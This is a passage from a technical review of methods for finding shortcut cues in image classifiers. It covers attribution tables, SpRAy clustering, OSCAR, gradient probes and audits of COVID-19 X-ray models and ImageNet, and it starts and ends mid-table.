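| Fishing | Grass | 3.18 | 4.53 | +1.35 |
| | Sea | 3.34 | 3.76 | +0.42 |
| | River | 3.88 | 3.88 | 0 |
| | Sky | 4.17 | 4.59 | +0.42 |
| | Water | 4.22 | 4.53 | +0.31 |
| | Person | 4.32 | 3.87 | −0.45 |
| | Tree | 4.34 | 4.39 | +0.05 |

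The person gained influence in all three classes, while rock lost influence in climbing and water lost it in diving. But many surroundings kept their influence. In fishing, the river's rank did not change, and the sea rose to first place because grass fell even further. In diving, mountains rose to first place, possibly because some of the added images showed people diving from cliffs. Hinns and Martens expected the person to rank first in every list, since the person performs the action, but the person did so in only one of the six, the less-biased model's list for climbing.

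If the person moves up a place in an image's ranking, another region has to move down, so the person's gain and the rock's loss are partly the same finding. Ranks are also hard to compare between classes, because an image with three named regions can only have ranks from 1 to 3.

### Why the surroundings kept their influence

Hinns and Martens attribute the remaining reliance to the substantial number of training images that still contained the shortcut. They do not report how many test images they added, but even if they had added all of them, only 105 of 431 climbing images (24%), 159 of 679 diving images (23%) and 42 of 205 fishing images (20%) would have shown unusual surroundings.

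The kind of image they added probably matters too. A picture of a climber on an ice cliff shows that climbing can happen without rock. But if nearly every rock wall in the mixed training set still belongs to a climbing picture, a network that detects rock will still classify those pictures correctly. Rock becomes a less reliable cue only when the set includes pictures of rock without climbing, such as the cliff diver.

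### Horses, zebras and a watermark

In the watermark experiment, Hinns and Martens could control how common the cue was. They took horse and zebra pictures from ImageNet and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. The text varied, but the colour and size did not. They trained one network for each of nine watermarking rates, from 0% to 100% of the zebras, and computed the tables on test images that all carried the watermark. These are the ranks they report for six of the nine rates:

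| Zebras with a watermark in training | Share of all training images without one | Watermark's mean rank | Watermark's place among 12 regions | Mean rank of the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 9.50 | 11th | 3.84 |
| 10% | 95% | 9.74 | 12th | 3.91 |
| 15% | 92.5% | 4.98 | 2nd | 4.37 |
| 20% | 90% | 3.88 | 1st | 4.22 |
| 25% | 87.5% | 2.27 | 1st | 4.68 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.92 | 1st | 5.56 |

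The second column assumes equally many horses and zebras. No horse has a watermark, so at a rate of 50% the unmarked pictures are all the horses (50% of the training set) and half of the zebras (25%). A network that used only the watermark would classify the horses and the marked zebras correctly, or 75% of the training set. To do better, it has to learn what zebras look like. Hinns and Martens say this is why the eyes and other parts of the animal stayed influential. At a rate of 100% the watermark alone is enough. The network trained at that rate apparently learned nothing else, since it classified every unmarked test picture as a horse.

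Lowering the rate puts the watermark on fewer pictures, but it remains just as reliable a sign of a zebra because every marked picture still shows one. Rock would likewise remain just as reliable a sign of climbing in BAR if the added images included climbers without rock but no pictures of rock without climbers.

#### Did the tables give an earlier warning than accuracy?

Hinns and Martens also measured how much accuracy rose when they added watermarks to the test images. At a training rate of 25%, it rose by only 3.6 percentage points, although the watermark already ranked first. At 100%, it rose from 50% to 100%. They conclude that the tables reveal reliance on the watermark well before accuracy does.

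This comparison favours the tables. A watermark-only network can reach 100% accuracy only if the horses in the test set have no watermark, so the test must have added watermarks only to zebras. Adding a watermark to a zebra that the network already recognises cannot improve accuracy, so a network that recognises 95% of unmarked zebras can gain at most 5% of the zebras, or 2.5% of all test images. Pasting the watermark onto horses would avoid this limit and measure the spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues used, and it might well have exposed the shortcut at lower rates.

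The tables may also have missed a shortcut. In *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, Hinns and Martens (2024) put watermarks on 10% of the horses in a training set, then used an image generator to paint over the watermarks. This changed the prediction in 24.5% of the images where the segmentation model had found a watermark. In the 2025 experiment, the watermark ranked last at a 10% rate. The two experiments used different networks and marked different animals, and the 2024 one lacked the control of painting over an unimportant corner. Still, an auditor should not take a low rank as proof that a network ignores a cue.

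#### The conflict with the salience experiment

Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps highlighted a watermark most strongly in networks trained without any watermarks. But in Hinns and Martens's tables, the watermark ranked second to last for a network trained that way. The random corners do not explain the difference, because Clark and colleagues got equivalent results when they varied their watermark's position.

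The results may be compatible, because the two teams compared the watermark with different things. Clark and colleagues compared the watermark's area with the average over the whole picture, including the background. Hinns and Martens compared it with eyes, manes and other parts of the animal, which may score well above that average. The watermark, when present, was also a perfectly reliable cue in the zebra pictures but not in the cat and dog pictures.

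The rise from 11th place to first is good evidence that the tables can respond to training. But Hinns and Martens did not train a network on images with watermarks spread equally over horses and zebras. Its training data would have included the watermark, but the watermark would not have worked as a shortcut, so a useful table should rank it low for that network.

### How much the action-recognition comparison can establish

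Hinns and Martens compare one biased network with one less-biased network in three of the six classes. They do not report either network's accuracy, although they note that accuracy on BAR's training and test sets would help to measure the shortcut. They give the number of images behind each rank for other datasets but not for BAR, and they do not state whether the tables cover training or test images.

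Chance differences between training runs could explain much of the change in the ranks. When Nam and colleagues trained an ordinary network on BAR three times, its accuracy on the climbing test images was 59.05%, plus or minus 17.48 points. The person's rank in climbing changed by 0.34 between Hinns and Martens's two networks, and without repeated runs we can't tell whether that is more than chance would produce.

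Memorisation is another possible explanation. In the 2024 paper, a similar small network trained on BAR classified 99.43% of the training images correctly but only 21.41% of the test images, less than the 24.3% it would have got right by always answering "diving". Hinns and Martens attribute the gap to backgrounds, but a network that had memorised its 1,941 training pictures would also fail on new ones. Accuracy on new pictures with the usual surroundings would distinguish the two explanations, but BAR has no such test set. If the 2025 networks also memorised their training images, cropping and flipping may have changed the tables simply by making memorisation harder.

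#### An intervention on the same dataset

Hinns and Martens ran an intervention test in 2024, but they did not edit the BAR images to check their 2025 tables. In the 2024 test, they divided every training image into regions, blurred one region at a time and recorded whether the prediction changed. For climbing, blurring rock caused 46.2% of all the changes, blurring trees caused 11.7%, and blurring the person caused less than 4%.

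This supports the view that the 2024 network used rock as a shortcut, but it only partly fits the 2025 table, where the rock and the person were almost tied, at 2.21 and 2.25. The networks may have differed. Rock also usually covers more of the picture than the climber, so blurring it is a bigger edit, and rock appears in nearly every climbing image, so it has more chances to change a prediction.

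The results for the other classes, in the appendix of *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts*, are much weaker. Blurring water changed two predictions in diving, which has 520 training images. In fishing, blurring the sea changed six and blurring a river changed five. These results don't confirm the shortcuts in diving and fishing, but the network may still rely on water, because blurred water still looks like water, a weakness of the edit that Hinns and Martens acknowledge. In throwing, blurring the person changed 85 predictions, more than blurring anything else, so the network seems to have used the person in at least one class.

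#### What an auditor would have noticed

No one tested whether a viewer who did not know about the bias could find it in these tables. Rock ranks first for climbing, which might not worry her, since people climb rocks. Sky ranks first for diving, although the training pictures were taken underwater. The segmentation model may have mislabeled blue water as sky, or the ranking may be based on only a few images. Grass ranks first for fishing, so she would probably investigate riverbanks before water.

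An auditor who expects the person to rank first would be suspicious of all three lists from the biased model and two of the three from the less-biased model. The rule therefore flags a possible problem, but for diving and fishing it does not distinguish the network that Hinns and Martens tried to improve from the one they left alone.

The experiment's clearest evidence comes from comparing the two networks, and this comparison required images from the OOD test set. An auditor without such images could not train the less-biased model and would see only the biased model's ranks. If she had them, she could measure the network's accuracy on them directly.

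### Separating augmentation from added examples

The less-biased model differs from the biased one in both its training images and its augmentation, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered. To separate them, one would need four kinds of network:

| | No augmentation | Cropping and flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Usual surroundings only | A (the biased model) | B |
| Some test-like examples | C | D (the less-biased model) |

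Let each letter also stand for the mean rank of rock in the climbing images. The difference between the two networks that Hinns and Martens trained is then

D − A = (B − A) + (C − A) + (D − B − C + A).

The first term is the effect of augmentation alone, the second is the effect of the added examples alone, and the third is any extra effect of combining them. Hinns and Martens measured only the total, 0.82. Augmentation could account for all of it or none of it. It could even have made the network rely more on rock, if the added examples outweighed that effect.

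Other results on BAR are weak evidence that the examples helped more than the augmentation. Nam and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the biased images with cropping and flipping, and it averaged only 51.85% on the test set. In *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024), an ordinary network averaged 68.00% when 1% of its training images were counterexamples. But the training procedures may have differed in other ways, and neither paper reports results for the same network without augmentation.

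A fair comparison would replace some of the usual images with test-like ones instead of adding to them, so that all four training sets are the same size. It would also hold out two sets of images, one with usual and one with unusual surroundings, and use them to measure accuracy and compute the tables for every network. Low accuracy on both sets would point to memorisation, while low accuracy on only the unusual set would suggest a shortcut.

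Each kind of network would need several training runs. If ranks vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, then n runs of each kind give a standard error of s/√n for the average effect of augmentation or of the examples, and 2s/√n for the extra effect of combining them. With an illustrative s of 0.3, nine runs of each kind would give standard errors of 0.1 and 0.2. That would be enough to detect a change of 0.34 in the person's rank if either augmentation or the examples caused all of it, but probably not if each caused half.

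Testing cropping and flipping separately would also help. Flipping should do little to reduce the network's reliance on a rock wall, because a mirrored rock wall is still a rock wall. A crop can remove the rock, but it can also remove the climber and leave only rock under the label "climbing". Finally, the experimenters could replace the rock behind climbers and insert rock behind people doing other things, then measure how often each network changes its prediction.

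## How well class summaries recover hidden subgroups

A segment attribution table can only rank regions that someone has named. SpRAy clusters the heatmaps of a class without needing named regions, so it might reveal a subgroup of images for which the model uses an unsuspected cue. Delzer and Bender tested this on datasets in which they knew the cue for every image, so they could count how many images landed in the right subgroup. They wanted to use the subgroups in place of group labels, which most methods for correcting a biased model require.

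### Five datasets with few counterexamples

| Dataset | Classes | Shortcut cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square on a plain background | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue with or without breast cancer metastases | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
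| Follicles | Ovarian follicles at an early or a growing stage | Size of the follicle |

Delzer and Bender made two versions of each dataset except Follicles. In the symmetric version, the cue has one value in 98% of class A and the opposite value in 98% of class B. In the asymmetric version, both values are equally common in class A, and one value appears in 98% of class B. Every version has 800 training and 200 validation images, so each minority group has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles is a real collection of 1,507 images with a natural correlation and much larger minority groups.

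They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each version and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. Every test set except the one for Follicles contained far more counterexamples than its validation set.

| Dataset version | Validation accuracy | Average group accuracy (test) | Worst-group accuracy (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
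| Squares, asymmetric | 92.0% | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 77.5% | 59.4% | 1.0% |
| Blond, symmetric | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 89.0% | 76.2% | 40.6% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 88.5% | 75.4% | 42.1% |
| Follicles | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

The network with the highest validation accuracy, 99%, got only 9.2% right in its worst test group. In seven of the nine cases, the network classified every training image correctly, including the counterexamples, which it had evidently memorised, so group labels for the training images would not have exposed the shortcut. Among the symmetric versions, the damage was smallest for gender, probably because a network has to combine many facial features to recognise it.

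### What SpRAy recovered

Delzer and Bender applied SpRAy to the training and validation images together, so each minority group had ten members, except in Follicles. They report label accuracy, the share of images in a SpRAy group that belong there. The counts of correct members in this table follow from that share:

| Dataset version | Minority group | True size | Size of SpRAy group | Correct members | Label accuracy |
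|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| | Bright square, bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 | 81.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square, dark background | 10 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Smiling, symmetric | Not smiling, bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 | 20.0% |
| | Smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 | 58.3% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | Smiling, bold watermark | 10 | No usable labels | | |
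| Blond, both versions | All | 10 each | No usable labels | | |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Healthy, rarer hospital | 10 | No usable labels | | |
| | Metastases, rarer hospital | 10 | 11 | 8 | 72.7% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Metastases, rarer hospital | 10 | 11 | 9 | 81.8% |
| Follicles | Early stage, large | 125 | 92 | 70 | 76.1% |
| | Growing, small | 114 | 145 | 92 | 63.4% |

The groups for background brightness are nearly perfect. The 20% for non-smiling faces with a bold watermark is well above chance, since the group contains six of the ten images it should, and a random selection of 30 from that class would contain fewer than one on average. But an auditor who didn't know the cue would have to work out what those six images have in common when the other 24 also have the watermark, only fainter.

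SpRAy did not always find a cue, even when a network relied on it strongly. The network for asymmetric Smiling classified only 1% of its worst group correctly, yet Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels from its maps.

An auditor who doesn't know which cue to look for would probably do worse than these figures. Delzer and Bender almost never got usable groups from k-means or the three other clustering algorithms they tried, so they plotted the maps as points on a plane and outlined the groups by hand. They tried many settings and knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the results.

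### Why the clusters went wrong

The minority groups may have been too small to form their own clusters. Ten images cluster together only if their maps are mostly each other's nearest neighbours, which is unlikely for ten varied faces. The clustering algorithms also performed poorly on groups of such unequal size.

Subgroup size is not the only factor, however. In asymmetric Camelyon17, each hospital supplied 250 of the healthy-tissue images, yet SpRAy assigned only about two thirds of them to the right hospital, when guessing would have got half right.

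Continuous cues are also hard to divide into subgroups. The watermark's opacity ranges from 0 to 1, and Delzer and Bender labelled it "bold" from the midpoint upwards. Two faces with opacities of 0.49 and 0.51 therefore have different labels but should have almost identical maps. Many follicles are also close to the boundary between small and large. Some of the measured error comes from splitting a continuous range in two, and this error matters less to an auditor who only wants to discover that opacity or size plays a role.

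The choice of layer had the strongest effect on the results. For Squares, an intermediate layer separated bright from dark backgrounds better than the layer just before the output, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last two layers. An auditor cannot choose the settings by looking at the heatmaps, because readable maps often gave poor groups on the CelebA faces and worse-looking maps often gave good groups on Squares.

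Finally, some clusters followed cues that nobody had planted. A few Camelyon17 images had a black bar across part of the picture, and in the symmetric version all the images with the bar showed healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped them together instead of separating the hospitals by colour. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender count these cases as failures because they needed labels for the planted cue, but an auditor searching for unknown shortcuts would want to know about the black bar.

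It is unclear whether the network used the bar. Pasting the bar onto images with metastases would have tested this, but Delzer and Bender left that test out of their study. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment gives some reason to doubt that the network used it, because their heatmaps highlighted a conspicuous mark whether or not the network had learned to rely on it. The SpRAy results cover only networks that had learned a shortcut, so they do not show how often a network that had not learned one would produce equally suggestive clusters.

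ExMap, which Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer introduced in 2024, also clusters explanation heatmaps to make up for missing group labels. Like SpRAy, it assumes that the maps differ between images with and without the cue. Newer methods also use evidence from other networks or from the model's errors.

### OSCAR: comparing three networks

A heatmap reflects both what a network has learned and what stands out in the picture. Maps of the same picture from other networks can help to separate the two. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations*, use this idea in a method called OSCAR. It requires the auditor to name an attribute that might serve as a shortcut cue, such as the patient's sex, and it compares three networks:

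- the audited model
- a baseline model for the same task, whose training data show little or no correlation between the attribute and the label
- an attribute model, which learns to predict the attribute from the baseline model's training images

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every test image with each network.
2. Divide the image into regions, for example with a grid or an anatomical atlas, and rank the regions by their mean attribution.
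3. Take the median rank of each region over all images, which gives one rank profile per network.
4. Measure how similar the profiles of the audited model (T) and the attribute model (S) are after accounting for the baseline model (B).

The last step uses a partial correlation, which one can write in terms of ordinary correlations r as

ρ = (r_TS − r_TB r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²)).

Suppose r_TS is 0.6. If both profiles correlate with the baseline at 0.8, perhaps because all three networks concentrate on the middle of the face, ρ is (0.6 − 0.64) / 0.36 ≈ −0.11, and the similarity gives no sign of a shortcut. If both correlations with the baseline are only 0.2, ρ is (0.6 − 0.04) / 0.96 ≈ 0.58. To locate the shortcut, the method calculates how much each region contributes to ρ.

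Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour and gender in CelebA, on fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and on Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. For the first two datasets, the audited models learned from 10,000 images with only 25 in each of the two minority groups. The partial correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for the faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans.

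Achara and colleagues also trained models on data with more counterexamples, because high partial correlations alone would not show that the method detects a shortcut. As the minority groups grew from 25 to 2,000 images each, worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell. It approached zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. The contribution maps for the faces shifted from the lower face towards the hair.

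Over the same range, a simple classifier could read the attribute from the model's inner activations almost equally well. For one type of network on the faces, the classifier's AUC was 0.982 with 25 counterexamples per group and 0.972 for the baseline model. OSCAR's results therefore depended on more than whether the network contained gender information. This partly answers the objection from Clark and colleagues' experiment. If a feature attracts attribution in every network because it is conspicuous, much of that effect should also appear in the baseline's profile and cancel out when the two are compared.

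Achara and colleagues then used the contribution maps to weaken the suspicious regions inside the network and strengthen the regions it shared with the baseline. For one network on the faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. With shuffled maps it averaged 21.1%, so the location of the regions mattered. On the X-rays it changed little, rising from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and falling from 34.6% to 33.4% for the other. They chose the strength of the adjustment using three quarters of a balanced test set and measured the result on the remaining quarter, so the improvement also depended on data that break the correlation.

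The significance test is probably too lenient. It shuffles the regions and checks how often the shuffled profiles match as well as the real ones. But the heatmaps came from a late layer with low resolution, so neighbouring regions have similar scores. Shuffling removes this similarity between neighbours, which makes chance agreement look rarer than it is.

OSCAR works without anyone marking the shortcut in the images, but it requires the attribute's value for the images that train the other two networks, and enough counterexamples to train a baseline. In CelebA, the baseline's training set contained 1,374 blond men. An auditor with such data could measure the audited model's accuracy on blond men directly, as Achara and colleagues did before applying their method. OSCAR can then help her find where in the picture the evidence lies, if the images are roughly aligned. It cannot replace an OOD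 test set, and it will not reveal an attribute she has not thought of.

### Spatial shortcut groups

OSCAR produces one map for the whole dataset, so it can miss a cue that only some images contain. If 20 of 100 images have a tag in the same corner, the tag will barely change that corner's median rank. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the three networks separately for each image.

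For each image they compute two partial correlations. Shortcut alignment compares the audited model with the attribute model after accounting for the baseline, as in OSCAR. Task alignment compares the audited model with the baseline after accounting for the attribute model. They record which grid cells raise each correlation, join the two resulting maps into one row of numbers and stack the rows of all N images in a table V. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones,

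V ≈ WH,

in which no entry is negative. Each row of H is a recurring spatial pattern, and each row of W gives the strength of every pattern in one image. They usually extracted eight patterns, which they call shortcut groups. An image can belong to several of them.

The auditor inspects each pattern together with the images that show it most strongly. In one CelebA group, nine of the ten most typical images showed men, eight showed blond people, and the model misclassified nine. This group largely matches the blond men who were rare in the training data. In the X-rays, the shortcut patterns mostly highlighted the area around the breast shadow or below the lungs, while the task patterns highlighted the lungs.

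Achara and colleagues also tested whether the groups help to find errors. They split a balanced test set in half, estimated the error rate ε_k of each group k on one half, and gave each image x in the other half the risk score

s(x) = Σ_k π_k(x) ε_k,

where π_k(x) is the share of group k in the image. Inspecting 20% of the images at random would find 20% of the errors. The table shows what share of the errors fell among the 20% of images with the highest risk. The last two columns use a single alignment score instead of the groups. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet.

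| Dataset | Network | Shortcut groups | Low task alignment | High shortcut alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ViT | 63.5% | 64.8% | 36.5% |
| | ResNet | 59.3% | 63.5% | 35.0% |
| Chest X-rays | ViT | 57.1% | 60.8% | 27.8% |
| | ResNet | 40.2% | 43.0% | 25.1% |
| Waterbirds | ViT | 48.1% | 46.2% | 29.8% |
| | ResNet | 73.8% | 79.5% | 36.7% |
| Camelyon17 | ViT | 43.4% | 55.3% | 17.1% |
| | ResNet | 46.2% | 53.6% | 19.7% |
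| Skin lesions | ViT | 40.2% | 44.2% | 20.7% |
| | ResNet | 31.5% | 34.5% | 18.8% |

Inspecting the groups always found more errors than random inspection, but using task alignment alone found even more in nine of ten cases. Shortcut alignment did little better than chance on the skin lesions and no better on Camelyon17. Most of the predictive power therefore seems to come from comparing the audited model with a less biased one. Each heatmap explains the class its network predicted, so when the two networks predict different classes, their heatmaps explain different classes, and this alone may lower task alignment. An auditor could find these images without heatmaps by comparing the two networks' predictions, but the evaluation does not include this simpler method.

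Masking gave mixed evidence that the shortcut maps mark what the model uses. Achara and colleagues covered an eighth of each picture and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. For the ResNet on CelebA, the gap was 27.6 percentage points before masking. If the maps were right, covering the cells with the highest shortcut contribution should have narrowed the gap, but it widened by 1.2 points. Covering the most important task cells widened it by 42.2 points, and covering random cells widened it by 10.9. For the ViT on X-rays, covering the shortcut cells narrowed the gap by 7.3 points, from 36.9 to 29.6.

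Weakening the shortcut regions inside the network worked better in some cases. It narrowed the gap by 13.8 points for the ViT on X-rays and by about five points for both networks on Waterbirds. It had little or no effect on Camelyon17 and the skin lesions, where the attribute was the source of the image and could affect colour or texture throughout it.

The maps are also easy to misread, because a bright cell may be one that the audited and attribute models both largely ignore. A cell raises the shortcut alignment if both models rank it higher than the baseline would predict, or if both rank it lower.

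The method needs the same three networks as OSCAR and examines one known attribute at a time. In the experiments, Achara and colleagues fitted the patterns to balanced test images with known errors. They suggest that auditors first use other methods to find candidate attributes, so the method describes how a suspected shortcut varies across images but does not discover an unsuspected one.

### Gradient probes on concepts

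In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) use the model's errors instead of attribute labels. Suppose a model recognises landbirds partly by vegetation. When it mistakes a waterbird for a landbird, vegetation is often the reason, and removing it would help correct the error. When it fails to recognise a landbird over water, adding vegetation would help. Features of the bird itself should show this pattern less strongly, because the missed landbird already has them and the waterbird has none to remove.

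The method tests this on the network's inner activations:

1. Take the images that the model assigns to a class, cut them into patches and record the activations a of each patch near the end of the network. Use non-negative matrix factorisation to express these activations as mixtures of about ten concepts.
2. For each misclassified image, compute how the loss L for the correct label depends on the activations and take one step that reduces it: a′ = a − d ∇L, where d is the step size.
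3. Check which concepts are active before and after the step.
4. Among images of the class that the model missed, compute the share in which a concept switches on, minus the share in which it switches off. Among images that the model wrongly assigned to the class, compute the share in which it switches off, minus the share in which it switches on. The bias score is the mean of the two results.

If vegetation switches on in 80% of the missed landbirds and off in 60% of the false landbirds, with no changes in the other direction, its score is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts with scores above 0.55. The auditor then looks at the patches that most strongly activate a flagged concept.

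On Waterbirds, where bird type and background had a 95% correlation in training, the patches for the flagged concepts showed mostly background. An automatic labelling program gave the common concepts labels such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds. Setting the flagged concepts to zero raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. The concepts thus pass an intervention test, although the intervention changed the network's activations rather than the images.

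The results on CelebA are harder to interpret. The flagged concepts included hair length, lips, eye make-up and dark backgrounds, and none correlated above 0.4 with the gender label. Removing them still raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. Removing random concepts gave 45.4% on average, but with a spread of 17.9 points. Gender may be too spread out over the face for any one type of patch to represent it, in which case the method finds pieces of the cue that the auditor has to combine. Some flagged concepts also showed blond or dark hair, so the method may mix the core feature with the shortcut.

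Vitry and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label and, as a control, on digits whose colour did not. No concept in the control models scored above 0.7, but at the usual threshold of 0.55 the method still flagged one or two concepts per model on average. Removing them reduced worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the audit data. Even in the models that did rely on colour, removing the flagged concepts did not help and sometimes did considerable harm. Vitry and colleagues suspect that colour and shape share directions in this small network.

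Of these newer methods, gradient probes come closest to an audit without an OOD test set. The auditor needs access to the network's activations, labelled images the model has not trained on, and enough model errors. The errors must include counterexamples, which are rare if the audit images share the training correlation. Vitry and colleagues found the score less reliable for the digits in that situation.

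A network may make only a few validation errors. Delzer and Bender's network for symmetric Squares made five on 200 validation images, and its average group accuracy of 49.7% implies that four of them were counterexamples. An auditor who looked at those five images might notice the unusual backgrounds. For symmetric Camelyon17, the network made only two errors, both on counterexamples from the same class. Gradient probes would then have missed images for that class but no images wrongly assigned to it, and the other class would have only wrongly assigned images, so the probes could not compute a complete score for either.

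## Audits of real datasets and published models

In the subgroup experiments, some of SpRAy's clusters corresponded to a black bar that no experimenter had added. Auditors of existing datasets and models have found many more such cues. Nobody knows in advance which cues these models rely on, so auditors must also show that a model relies on each cue they find.

### The horse tag and the padded aeroplanes

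The source tag on the PASCAL VOC horse pictures went unnoticed for several years while researchers used the dataset as a benchmark. Accuracy scores did not reveal it. The Fisher vector model that relied on the tag reached an average precision of 80.5% on horses, close to the 81.6% of the neural network that ignored it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two models class by class, they found large gaps in classes such as birds, dogs and sheep, but not in horses, boats and aeroplanes, for which the Fisher vector model used the tag, water and sky respectively.

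Lapuschkin and colleagues first saw the tag on the horse pictures in individual heatmaps. SpRAy then recovered it, along with a group of pictures that the model classified partly by show-jumping hurdles. The tag is therefore evidence that SpRAy can recover a cue its users already know. The padding on the aeroplane pictures is better evidence, because the researchers had at first overlooked it. The network needed square inputs, so they had extended the pictures by repeating the border pixels, which around an aeroplane were mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output. Nobody could have found this cue by looking at the original photographs, because the padding was added in preprocessing.

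### COVID-19 detectors on chest X-rays

In 2020, several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, had reason to suspect shortcuts even without an explanation method, because the developers had taken the positive and negative images from different sources. Any difference between the sources then predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

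DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way. Their 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific publications and from websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain. Networks trained on the Valencian images also did badly elsewhere, even though their positive and negative images came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem. The problem also persisted when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Valencian image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in what "positive" meant did not explain the drop in performance.

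DeGrave and colleagues used explanations to find out which cues the classifiers relied on. The attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that indicate the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on published figures, and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained a generator to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and positive ones into negative. The generator changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the converted images to the new class. Together, the changes are therefore enough to flip a prediction, but this test doesn't show how much the markers contribute.

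To test the markers separately, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between positive and negative images. Inserting a marker more common on positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so editing artifacts do not explain the result. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, where they appeared more often in positive images, also raised the odds.

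The external test did not reveal every shortcut. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, and patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. A COVID-19 classifier that uses such cues can therefore keep part of its accuracy at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that less than half of the performance came from signs of the disease, because half came from cues that failed at other hospitals and some of the rest probably came from cues that still worked there.

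*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests datasets directly, using classifiers called "detectives" that each respond to one property, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate a dataset's positive X-rays from its negative ones, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. Detectives for sharpness and contrast could separate them in COVIDx, an early open dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, was the source of DeGrave and colleagues' positive images from Valencia. This result is compatible with theirs, because they had combined those images with negatives from another collection, and each detective detects only the property it was built for.

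### Class-wise components in ImageNet

ImageNet is too large to study one heatmap at a time. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all of ImageNet for harmful features. They counted a feature as harmful only if it alone, without the class object, makes a network predict the class. They looked for groups of training images that raise the score of a class in the same way.

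1. For an image x, take the activations φ(x) of the last hidden layer and multiply each by its weight for class k. The result is a list of numbers ψ(x), and the score of the class is their sum plus a constant.
2. Apply principal component analysis to the lists of all training images of the class. This yields directions v₁, v₂, … along which the images differ most. If some hummingbird pictures contain a bird feeder and others do not, one direction may capture that difference.
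3. Compute how much each component l contributes to the score of an image: α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × ((ψ(x) − ψ̄) · v_l), where ψ̄ is the class average. The contributions and a constant add up to the score, f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant.
4. For each of the 128 components with the most variance, start from a plain grey image and change it slightly to make α_l as large as possible. Keep the ten components whose images the network assigns to the class with the highest confidence.
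5. Show a person these ten images, each with the five training pictures that have the highest α_l and with heatmaps. The person marks a component as spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than the class object, the training pictures consistently show the same thing, and the heatmaps lie mostly off the object.

The fourth step requires an adversarially robust network, one trained to withstand small input changes designed to fool it. With an ordinary network, this step would produce meaningless noise.

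A machine-learning researcher marked 337 components in 13 hours, spending about 45 seconds on each class. After a second person checked them, 322 features in 230 classes remained. One was the feeder in hummingbird pictures, which was fully visible in 15% of the training pictures for that class and partly visible in another 15%. Others included graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus for koalas and jets of water for fireboats.

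To confirm such features, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages, another collection, by α_l and looked for pictures that showed the feature without the object. They found 77 that four networks all classified as hummingbirds, and 179 for freight cars. Three of the four were ordinary networks that had played no part in the search, so the cues do not depend on the robust network. Some of the pictures showed bees on a feeder, and the networks still predicted "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

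#### Measuring reliance with Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues then built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 features. They used the AUC to measure how well a network's probability for a class separates real test pictures of that class from pictures that show only the feature. They also tested a correction, SpuFix, which subtracts each spurious component's contribution α_l when that contribution is positive.

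| Network | Training data | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
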